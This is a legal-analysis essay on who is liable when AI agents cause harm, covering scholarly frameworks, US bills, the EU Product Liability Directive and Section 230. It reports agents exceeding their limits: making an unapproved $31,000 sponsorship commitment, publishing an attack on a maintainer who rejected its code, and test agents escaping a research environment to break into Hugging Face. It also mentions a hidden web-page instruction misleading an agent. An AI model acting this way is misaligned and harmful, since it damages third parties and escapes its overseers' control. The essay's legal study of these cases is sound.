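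Gervais and Nay would attribute an agent's conduct to human principals. They use several factors to decide whether that conduct should count as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and they support this with experiments in which agents kept pursuing a goal and formed their own strategies. Under their approach, the same act could count as intentional in a contract dispute but not in a criminal trial. That flexibility is attractive, but a company would find the result harder to predict than under a fixed rule.

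Mukherjee and Chang look for human fault in features of the system that a court can observe. Their framework uses three of these as evidence:

- **Goal-directedness** is evidence of intention. A system that its developer rewarded for getting around copyright protection suggests that the developer intended infringement. A goal such as maximising engagement at all costs might only suggest recklessness or negligence.
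- **Predictive processing** is evidence of foresight. If the system's own logs flagged a risk, the developer can hardly say that nobody could have foreseen it, just as a drug company cannot deny knowing about a side effect in its own trial data.
- **Safety architecture** is evidence of care. A court compares the safeguards with what a reasonable developer would have built, using Hand's formula and evidence such as whether the company tested the system against deliberate misuse.

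The framework then maps how each person and system contributed, so that a court can divide the blame among developers, deployers and users. Mukherjee and Chang would also count what a model learned in training as evidence of what the developer should have known, though they leave the limits to the courts. This is the framework's weakest part, because a model trained on much of the internet has processed warnings about nearly everything that can go wrong, including frozen pipes. If all of those warnings counted, almost any harm would be foreseeable. The logs are better evidence, but a company that fears their use in court might stop recording risks.

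### Tool use, joint planning and drift

Yao starts with how the person's plan relates to what the agent did. He draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan and act together, but does not claim that software really shares a plan with anyone. Yao sorts each harmful step into one of three categories.

In *tool use*, the person controls every step, and ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply. In *joint planning*, one side sets the goal and the other carries it out. If the agent chooses the means, Yao applies the test for independent contractors, so a user who did not control or approve a harmful means is usually not responsible for it. The developer or deployer may be responsible if it gave the agent too much freedom. A professional who follows the agent's advice must check it, and the developer must not hide how uncertain the advice is. In *autonomous drift*, the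 agent has replaced the person's goal with another.

A court would tell these apart by reading the agent's log and asking four questions about the harmful step. Did a person set a goal? Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did the agent take a risky action, such as one that was irreversible or harmful to third parties, without asking first? The court would use the last answer to decide whether the agent should have asked for confirmation, but that answer alone would not determine the category.

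In the heating example, the user set the goal of a low bill, and the agent, which had access to the thermostat, turned off the heating, a bad but logical way to achieve it. This is joint planning, so the neighbour should probably hold the deployer responsible, since its product did not ask before leaving a home without heat in January.

Yao also discusses a real case, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He had never approved the sponsorship, but it was a means to the goal he had chosen.

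Yao compares drift to an employee's *frolic*, a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. An employer is not liable for harm the employee causes on a frolic. By analogy, the user would not be liable for an agent's drift, and the developer would be strictly liable for selling a system that could drift without checking back. The analogy is incomplete because a person injured during a frolic has a claim against the employee. Yao has to replace that claim with one in product liability, which brings back the disputes about what counts as a product and which losses are covered.

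### One hostile blog post

A case from February 2026 shows where these proposals differ. As Yao recounts it, a maintainer of a software project rejected a contribution from an autonomous coding agent, which then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and write a blog with little instruction, and had not read the post before it appeared.

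Assume that the post made a false and damaging factual claim. Assume also that the operator had seen no earlier warning signs, and that the developer had tested the system carefully but let it publish without human approval. The proposals would then probably lead to these results:

| Proposal | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | Liable if a careful publisher would have checked the post | Liable if it did not take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of false claims |
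| Mukherjee and Chang | Liable if the instructions and settings are evidence of fault | Liable if the goals, logs or safeguards are evidence of fault |
| Yao | Not liable for the drift itself, but may be liable for knowingly granting so much freedom | Liable for a design that allowed the agent to drift and publish without approval |

Mukherjee and Chang disagree with Yao most about the developer. Mukherjee and Chang treat the missing approval step as one design choice among others. Adding the step would mean the blog could no longer run without supervision, which may be why people want the product. On their view, a court might find that the developer had been careful enough, and the maintainer would then recover nothing from it. Yao thinks publishing factual claims about someone always needs confirmation, so careful testing would not protect the developer from liability.

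If a human employee had written the post for the operator's blog, the operator would normally have to answer for it. Ayres and Balkin do not want an operator to escape that responsibility by using software instead. Under Yao's framework, the agent's turn from fixing bugs to attacking a person looks like drift, and the further an agent strays from its instructions, the less its user has to answer for. That seems backwards for an operator who gave the agent hardly any instructions. Yao addresses this by separately considering how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent, and the operator's responsibility in this case depends mostly on that.

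Ayres and Balkin give the more sensible result. The maintainer can easily identify the operator's blog, and the operator could have read one post before publishing it. Strict product liability would be a poor substitute because it rarely covers harm to reputation, and it may not apply if the agent ran on free software that nobody was in the business of selling. Yao has the better answer to the problem of missing records. If a company controlled the logging and the logs are incomplete, a court could infer that the missing records would have supported the claimant. That would remove much of the temptation to stop recording risks, so other fault-based proposals should adopt it.

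Herbosch would question whether a new framework is needed. On his economic analysis, AI agents are mostly like other products, and tort law needs only limited adjustments for complexity, opacity and *benefit externalisation*, meaning benefits that go to people who do not pay for the system. For example, suppose an agent produces $100 of benefits, of which the deployer earns $30, and causes $50 of expected harm. Society gains $50 from its use, but a deployer that has to pay for all the harm loses $20 and withdraws it. Full liability can therefore discourage some useful systems, though a stranger harmed by the agent may ask why they should bear the loss instead.

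Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an agent from those who never had a choice, which fits the distinction between users and third parties well. His argument is persuasive for the heating agent, where a court can apply existing rules on careless design. But he restricts it to systems that perform specific, targeted tasks, so it less clearly covers a large group of agents with broad abilities whose developer has lost control of them.

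### The intrusion on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a research environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. There was no outside user or deployer, so OpenAI filled every role except the victim's. That makes it easier to identify a defendant than Stan (2026) suggested soon afterwards in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, which concluded that the law had no clear answer. Lopez (2026) likewise argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI.

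A claimant would have difficulty proving a case. Product liability hardly fits, because OpenAI was testing experimental models and had not sold them. Vicarious liability fails unless a human employee committed a tort. That leaves negligence, torts that require an intentional intrusion, and the hacking statute (the CFAA), which allows civil suits by victims as well as prosecutions.

The act may be fairly easy to attribute to OpenAI under the CFAA. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit treated the software as a tool and the shopper as the person who accessed Amazon. Here no user stood between OpenAI and Hugging Face's servers. But the statute requires *intentional* access without authorisation, and nobody has shown that an OpenAI employee meant the agents to enter those servers. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that prosecutors had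 filed no charges and that two senators had proposed extending the statute to the operators of AI agents.

In tort law, a person who knows that an act is substantially certain to cause a result counts as intending it. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If this happened over 100,000 test runs, the chance in any one run would be below 0.1 percent, but some agents would almost certainly escape over a year. American tort law normally applies the rule only to a particular victim or a small group of likely victims. Knowing that some company will eventually suffer an intrusion is therefore strong evidence of carelessness but weak evidence of intent.

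The proposals would treat this evidence differently. Ayres and Balkin's first method would let a court presume that OpenAI intended the foreseeable consequences of its tests, so the intrusion might count as intentional. Under Gervais and Nay's proposal, a court could find intention in the agents' persistent conduct and attribute it to the company. Mukherjee and Chang would look at the goals OpenAI set, but a goal of scoring well on a test does not by itself suggest that the company wanted a break-in. Their other two kinds of evidence would be more useful, but mainly for showing negligence. In a criminal case, a court would probably want evidence of what people at the company knew and intended, because judges read unclear criminal statutes narrowly.

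Negligence looks like the better claim for Hugging Face. Duty(OpenAI, Hugging Face, take reasonable care in testing) does not depend on any customer or contract. The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. It also alleges that OpenAI discovered the problem only when Hugging Face reported it. If true, these facts would make the breach fairly easy to prove, and OpenAI would resemble the owner who already knows that the dog bites. Damages could be harder to recover, because a court might classify the cost of investigating and repairing the intrusion as purely financial loss, although the harm to Hugging Face's own systems gives it a stronger case than the hotel had.

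Hugging Face has decided not to sue, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). The company may have a claim to compensation that only it has the power to pursue. The same report says that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the incident, because state transparency laws cover only much more serious events, such as those that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries.

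California can enforce other duties, and on 16 November it sued two OpenAI companies for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger or interference that affects the public at large. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint, but it does not need to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

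Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants the court to stop the unfair practices, restore money that people and organisations lost because of them, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more. The state could enforce that order, but the next company whose servers an escaped agent enters would still have to bring its own claim.

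## How would recent bills divide liability between developer and deployer?

Under current law, the neighbour whose flat was flooded by somebody else's heating agent has to show that a company was careless or sold a defective product. Four American proposals from 2025 and 2026 would make claims against AI companies easier, mostly by putting more of the cost on developers. None is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

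### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue the developer on any of four grounds:

- The developer took too little care over the design. The claimant normally has to identify a reasonable alternative, such as a rule that keeps every home above 10°C.
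- The developer took too little care over instructions or warnings. It has a defence if the risk was obvious to an ordinary user, as frozen pipes probably are to most adults.
- The product did not live up to an express promise.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. The developer is then liable even if it "exercised all possible care".

The bill would also make it easier for the neighbour to prove a defect. A court could infer one without proof of exactly what went wrong inside the model if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes do not fully explain it. A product's design would include any "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that it never designed the agent to turn off the heating.

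The bill covers financial and reputational injury, which ordinary product liability mostly leaves out, so a person whom an agent defames could sue. A hotel company might not be able to, although the phrase "harm to business" appears in the bill's headings, because only individuals, classes of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general may bring a case, and the bill lists individuals separately from corporations. Read literally, the bill gives the hotel company a claim it has no power to enforce. The rules on defects also depend on a sale or distribution, so they fit poorly when an unreleased model attacks somebody during testing.

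The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for others. That includes the homeowner who told the heating agent to keep costs low. The company that sells the agent is also a deployer, but it designs and codes the agent too, so it is probably a developer alongside the company that trained the model.

A deployer is liable as if it were the developer when it intentionally misuses the system, or when it changes the system's purpose or function in a way the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Using the system as the developer intended is neither misuse nor such a change. A deployer that did neither can leave the case once the developer is a party, the court has jurisdiction over the developer, and the developer can pay any likely judgment.

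But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the court may make the deployer pay whatever the developer would have owed. If the heating company goes bankrupt in February, for example, a court could order the homeowner to pay the neighbour $8,000, even though the homeowner used the agent as intended. The homeowner could claim reimbursement, but only from the bankrupt company. This rule makes sense for a business that chose a supplier unable to pay for its mistakes. Congress could keep it for businesses and exempt people who use an agent at home.

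The clause on shared fault needs redrafting as well. It makes the developer and deployer "jointly and severally liable", which normally lets the neighbour collect the full $8,000 from either of them. But it limits this to "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". If the developer caused three quarters of the harm, the neighbour could be limited to collecting $6,000 from the developer and $2,000 from the deployer.

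Under the bill, neither a developer's contract with a deployer nor either company's terms and conditions may waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm the Act covers. In Hohfeld's scheme, the company that writes the terms has a disability and the other party has an immunity. The word "unreasonably" leaves room for a reasonable cap on liability. The ban also might not cover a clause that makes the deployer reimburse the developer, because such a clause does not reduce what the developer owes the neighbour. In that case, the developer could pay the neighbour $8,000 and recover all of it from the heating company.

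The AI LEAD Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after its enactment, even over earlier harm, according to the sponsors' summary (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*). A company that took every possible care in 2025 could therefore owe damages that no rule required at the time. The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) raises due process and fairness objections to this retroactive reach. It also questions whether claimants can easily show a defect "at the time of sale" in a system that keeps learning.

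### Different mental states for hacking

Hawley's bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, covers only hacking. It would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The senators announced it on 1 October 2026, according to a Hawley press release on Targeted News Service.

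The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out that the federal hacking statute (the CFAA) already covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and thereby recklessly causes damage. The firm suggests that a prosecutor could call it reckless to give a powerful model hacking tasks and some internet access with its safeguards disabled. This argument addresses only the damage, and the unauthorised access must still be intentional.

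*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would not bring such a charge under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, thinks that after several incidents companies can no longer say they did not know what their agents might do. But Justice Department guidance requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Knowing in general that agents sometimes escape probably does not meet that requirement.

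The Hawley–Murphy bill would remove the requirement that a human intended the break-in. Mills reports that a developer would be liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. This standard is close to negligence.

Accounts differ on what an operator must know to be liable. According to Mills, an operator is liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. In *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) writes that the operator must know the agent will recklessly cause the damage. If someone leaves a coding agent running overnight and it guesses a password and deletes files on a stranger's server, that person knew the agent was running but not that it would break in. The operator might be a criminal under Mills's version, but 葉's would almost never apply to an accident.

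Both versions also seem to require deciding whether the software was reckless, which raises the old problem of whether a program can disregard a risk. Hawley's earlier description avoided this by applying recklessness to a person or company. He said the bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). A court could then judge recklessness from what the operator knew about the agent and which permissions it granted.

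There is good reason to ask more of developers than of operators, since a developer can test what a model can do before anyone else uses it. 葉 reports Murphy's warning that executives could go to jail. Prison is harder to justify, because American criminal law seldom imprisons people for something they merely had reason to know. Congress could keep the "reason to know" standard for compensation and require actual knowledge for a crime. The bill would also let state attorneys general bring cases, so enforcement would not depend only on the Justice Department.

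### Liability despite reasonable care

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

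Limiting strict liability to harm to third parties has some appeal, because a user chose the agent and may have agreed to a price that reflects its risks, while the neighbour had no choice. But the developer of a general model would be liable for harm involving a thermostat it has never seen. It could charge deployers more if their products control heating, or make them promise to reimburse it. The deployer might then bear the cost, but the neighbour would not have to work out which company was at fault.

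The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, outlines a model bill for legislatures to adopt in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would impose strict liability only when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. A frontier model is a general-purpose system that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and is powerful enough to cause such harm.

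Only frontier developers would pay; deployers and end users would be exempt. Contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer would be void, which closes the loophole in the AI LEAD Act. If several frontier developers contributed to the harm, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then split it according to how much of the harm each had caused. A developer that releases a model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by other people's modified versions.

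Victims could sue alone or as a class, and attorneys general could seek civil penalties. Defendants could not avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own.

The thresholds would oddly make a victim's claim depend on how much harm the model does to other people. The institute would count harm per event or over any 12 months. If a model caused 60 deaths in March and 45 in November, the families of the March victims would have no claim under the bill until November, when the total passed 100. If the November accident had killed only 39 people, none of the families would have a claim under the bill. The institute's main argument for strict liability is that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory, but that is equally true after 99 deaths. A threshold based on training compute will also miss dangerous models if developers learn to build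 them with less compute.

The Institute for Law & AI would instead base liability on the type of harm. It recommends strict liability for developers and some deployers when AI contributes to attacks on critical infrastructure, or to harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A single death from a chemical weapon could be enough to trigger it. The institute worries that courts may treat a criminal's deliberate misuse as breaking the chain of causation, leaving the victim to sue a criminal who can't pay.

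### The European Union

The European Union has already adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which starts to apply on 9 December and makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. The maker of a defective component is also liable, and the injured person can collect the whole loss from either. A heating company therefore could not leave the case just because the model's developer is solvent, though a deployer sometimes could under the AI LEAD Act.

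Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if a company refuses. Courts can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract.

In other ways the directive is narrower than the American proposals. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data, so the user who overpaid by $720 would get nothing. A manufacturer also normally has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

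A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped claimants who have to prove fault, including those suing deployers. Under certain conditions, a court could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. A rejected job applicant who blames an employer's careless use of screening software therefore still depends on national law.

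| Proposal | Duty and its holder | Who holds the claim | Fault | Who may enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act: design and warnings | Developer: take reasonable care | Anyone harmed | Negligence | Individuals, classes, federal and state attorneys general |
| AI LEAD Act: promises and defects | Developer: keep express promises and sell no dangerously defective product | Anyone harmed | None, but the claimant must show a broken promise or a defect | The same |
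| AI LEAD Act: deployers | Deployer: as for a developer, after misuse or substantial modification | Anyone harmed | Intention for misuse; otherwise as for a developer | The same |
| AI Agent Accountability Act: operators | Operator: not to run an agent that recklessly hacks | The hacking victim | Knowledge, though accounts differ on what the operator must know | Federal and state attorneys general; victims in civil suits |
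| AI Agent Accountability Act: developers | Developer: maintain reasonable safeguards | The hacking victim | Knew or had reason to know of the agent's abilities | The same |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developer: pay for harm | Third parties | None | Third parties |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Frontier developer: pay for catastrophic harm | Victims | None | Victims, classes, attorneys general |
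| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, including of components: supply no defective product | Individuals | None, but there must be a defect | Individuals, in national courts |

### Is strict liability a duty not to harm?

The table uses "none" for two different rules. Suppose the heating company had added the 10°C rule and the pipe still froze on an exceptionally cold night. The agent would probably not be defective, so the neighbour would recover nothing under the AI LEAD Act or the EU directive. Under a rule like the CLAIM Act's, which does not depend on the developer's care, the neighbour might still recover $8,000.

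Hohfeld's scheme allows two readings of that second rule. The company may have had Duty(company, neighbour, cause no flood) all along. If so, it broke that duty, however careful it was, and the claim to $8,000 is a contrary-to-duty claim, like a claim to a late fee. Or the company may have had both Privilege(company, neighbour, supply the agent) and Duty(company, neighbour, pay $8,000 / flood). In that case it did nothing wrong, and paying the neighbour is a cost of running a lawful business.

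The second arrangement is familiar from *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). A crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the ship's owner pay. The usual rule for blasting is similar. A careful company may use explosives but has to pay for the damage they cause.

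The neighbour receives $8,000 on either reading, but the difference matters when a safeguard costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a better safeguard costs $100,000 and would prevent $80,000 in flood damage. A company with only a duty to pay may skip the safeguard and compensate the neighbours. If the company instead has a duty not to cause floods, doing so would mean planning to breach that duty. A court might then order the company to stop, or add punitive damages because it deliberately chose to harm people.

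A duty may be fair even if no amount of care can guarantee that a company will meet it. Contracts often oblige people to deliver a result, and a company that cannot prevent floods can decline to supply the agent.

The AI LEAD Act fits the duty reading better for defective products, because it describes selling one as a "violation" and allows injunctions and civil penalties. In the Future of Life Institute's bill, the comparison with blasting suggests a privilege to develop frontier models, combined with a duty to pay for disasters. But the bill's civil penalties suggest a wrong, since a state that only wanted to charge for a lawful activity would use a tax or a fee.

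The bill would give a company the privilege of developing a model with reasonable care, even if the model went on to cause 100 deaths, but the company would have to pay for them. The bill leaves negligence law in place, so a careless developer would still breach a duty to each person who died.

### Is new law needed?

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety depends on making creators "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, also argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules.

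Bessent's words describe the CLAIM Act better than they do present law, which mostly holds companies liable for carelessness and defects. Law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to extend liability further without new legislation if they regard AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

The White House has also relied on warnings and pledges. Its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies on 9 October to report incidents and repair any harm. Executives had signed safety commitments at the end of September. Trump called these "morally binding" (Roll Call), but a moral commitment does not give the neighbour a legal claim.

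Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He is probably right about some crimes, such as hacking, which requires intent. The gap in tort law is smaller and mainly concerns harm that occurs even though every company was careful and the product was not defective. The AI Agent Accountability Act mainly addresses the criminal gap, while the CLAIM Act addresses the tort gap.

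Not all lawyers who bring such cases want new statutes. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI providers, told Axios that consumer protection and product liability law can already meet much of the need. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, praised the common law's flexibility before Hawley's subcommittee but still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

Opponents of strict liability mainly fear that it would slow AI development. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Several Republican senators at the hearing stressed competition with China.

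The more harm remains after reasonable precautions, the more strict liability would slow a company down. The heating company's 10°C rule costs $20,000 a winter, much less than the floods it prevents. Suppose one flood still happens and causes $8,000 of damage. Under negligence law, a careful company spends $20,000 and the neighbour bears the loss. Under strict liability, the company also pays for the damage, which brings its total to $28,000. It adds the same rule in both cases, and the extra cost is eight cents for each of its 100,000 customers. Strict liability also gives it a reason to look for safeguards that no court would have thought to require.

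That is a small drawback to accept for compensating the neighbour, though strict liability could still drive out the agents Herbosch worries about, whose benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for them. For catastrophes, strict liability deters too little. If a developer has $50 billion and its model causes $200 billion of harm, the last $150 billion does not affect what it expects to pay. Mandatory insurance would only partly solve this problem, so strict liability cannot replace rules that prevent such disasters.

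Senate negotiators seem to want both liability and prevention. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a draft that combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers. Both drafts would also override state AI laws. If Congress displaced state tort claims as well, a new federal duty of care could leave the neighbour worse off unless the neighbour had the power to sue for its breach.

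## Who could be immune, and from what?

Some lawmakers want to protect AI companies from claims rather than make claims easier to bring. They usually call this protection "immunity", a word people use for at least five different things. Two of the table's examples come from *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on the most powerful AI models by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan.

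| Meaning of "immunity" | AI example | What the other side can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | A model's developer usually owes a hotel no duty of care to prevent purely financial loss. | Sue anyone who does owe it a duty |
| A duty with no private claim | Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report serious safety incidents, but only attorneys general could sue them for failing to. | Ask an attorney general to act |
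| A defence | A neighbour who sees water coming through the ceiling and ignores it for a day recovers less from the heating company. | Collect the rest |
| Someone else's promise to pay | A developer promises to cover a business customer's damages if a model's output infringes copyright. | Collect everything from the customer |
| Immunity proper | Under the FRONTIER Act, no federal official except the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model because of an imminent catastrophe. | Ask the Secretary to act |

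The last example is an immunity in Hohfeld's sense because an order from anyone else, including the President, would be unenforceable. By contrast, a developer that failed to report an incident would have broken a duty and could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company whose servers an escaped agent had entered would get none of that money.

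A ban on lawsuits is usually also an immunity in the strict sense, because it takes away the injured person's power to get damages but may leave the duty in place.

### Section 230

The best-known American legal immunity for technology companies is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a customer posts a lie about a hotel on a review site, the hotel can sue the customer but usually not the site.

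Text that an AI agent writes itself fits this rule badly. It doesn't protect a company from liability for information the company helped to create or develop, and a developer whose model composes a new sentence seems to have done at least that. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, and Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the law, have said that it does not protect generative AI. A company could still argue that its model only repeats what other people wrote. That argument is reasonable for an agent that quotes a hotel review word for word, but not for one that writes its own attack on a software maintainer.

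Section 230 is even less likely to cover what an agent does. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let a city forbid rental websites to process bookings for unlicensed homes, because the duty concerned the websites' own transactions, not what the hosts had written. Similarly, a neighbour who sues because an agent turned off the heating is not treating anyone as a publisher. Section 230 might matter if a hidden instruction on a hotel's web page misled the agent, since the hotel wrote that page. But the user could reply that the deployer was at fault for building an agent that followed the instruction.

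### The RISE Act

Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) on 12 June 2025. The bill would explicitly give AI developers immunity from civil liability for errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser, uses their products to serve a client.

Suppose an adviser lets an agent rebalance a client's savings, and it sells the wrong fund, which costs the client $50,000. The client could still sue the adviser. Neither of them could recover the money from the developer if it had met these conditions:

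- It published a model card before deployment, describing the product's training data, testing and limitations, and kept it up to date.
- It also published the model's specification, including its standing instructions and any guiding document used in training. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must explain each redaction.
- It gave professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.
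- It was not reckless and did not commit wilful misconduct.

The developer must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a material failure mode. If it is late, it loses the immunity only for later harm that the delay causes. The immunity never bars claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

Many deployers would qualify for the immunity, because the bill's definition of "developer" includes any company that markets an AI product under its own brand. The immunity also covers claims by people other than clients. If an engineer uses an agent to design a balcony that falls on a passer-by, the passer-by, like the engineer's client, has no claim against the developer. Read literally, the bill could even block a claim under the developer's own contract with the engineer, because contract claims are not on the list of state claims that survive.

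The definition of "error" is odd too. A false or misleading output or action counts only if a reasonable developer could have foreseen that it would cause harm. The immunity therefore applies most clearly where a negligence claim would be strongest. (A product's failure to do something it is supposed to be able to do also counts as an error, whether or not anyone could have foreseen the harm.)

According to the Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the bill does not create blanket immunity, because professionals remain responsible for their advice. The client who lost $50,000 could therefore still recover the money from the adviser, if the adviser was careless and can pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*, and will lapse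 in January unless Congress passes it. It would not affect the cases of the $540 hotel room or the flooded flat, because neither involved a professional serving a client.

### Immunity in return for a safety report

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning catastrophes such as mass casualties. A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. BillTrack50 notes that a developer could instead agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements or make a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The law would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

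OpenAI backed SB 3444 in April 2026, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and make developers liable if their models cause a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The bill went to the Senate's AI committee on 18 February, according to *Bill Status for SB 3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), and PPC Land reported a committee deadline of 24 April. Illinois lawmakers have since passed SB 315, a transparency bill.

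Under SB 3444, a careless developer could owe damages for one death but nothing for a disaster that killed hundreds of people. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would do almost the opposite, by making developers strictly liable only for catastrophes.

Texas offers a smaller reward for careful testing. Only the state's attorney general can sue under an AI law that took effect there in January 2026, and a company that discovers its own violation through testing has a defence. The defence gives companies a reason to look for problems, but it does not limit a neighbour's right to sue for negligence.

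### Taking power away from the states

Congress can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In Hohfeld's scheme, pre-emption places states under a disability and gives developers the matching immunity, so states cannot impose new duties on them. Whether it also affects people's claims against developers depends on the wording of the federal statute.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call). Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* objected that the draft would strip states of their power immediately while Congress put off federal safeguards. Another critic told the Washington Examiner that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

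The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on 23 July, grew out of that draft. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. This pre-emption has no expiry date. "New" could mean duties that states create after the Act or any duty the Act does not contain. Trahan's office said in July that the clause targeted existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, which supports the second reading.

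States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, and regulate how deployers and users use AI. A neighbour could therefore still bring an ordinary negligence claim. The main loss would be political, since a state that thought the federal reporting rules too weak could not add its own.

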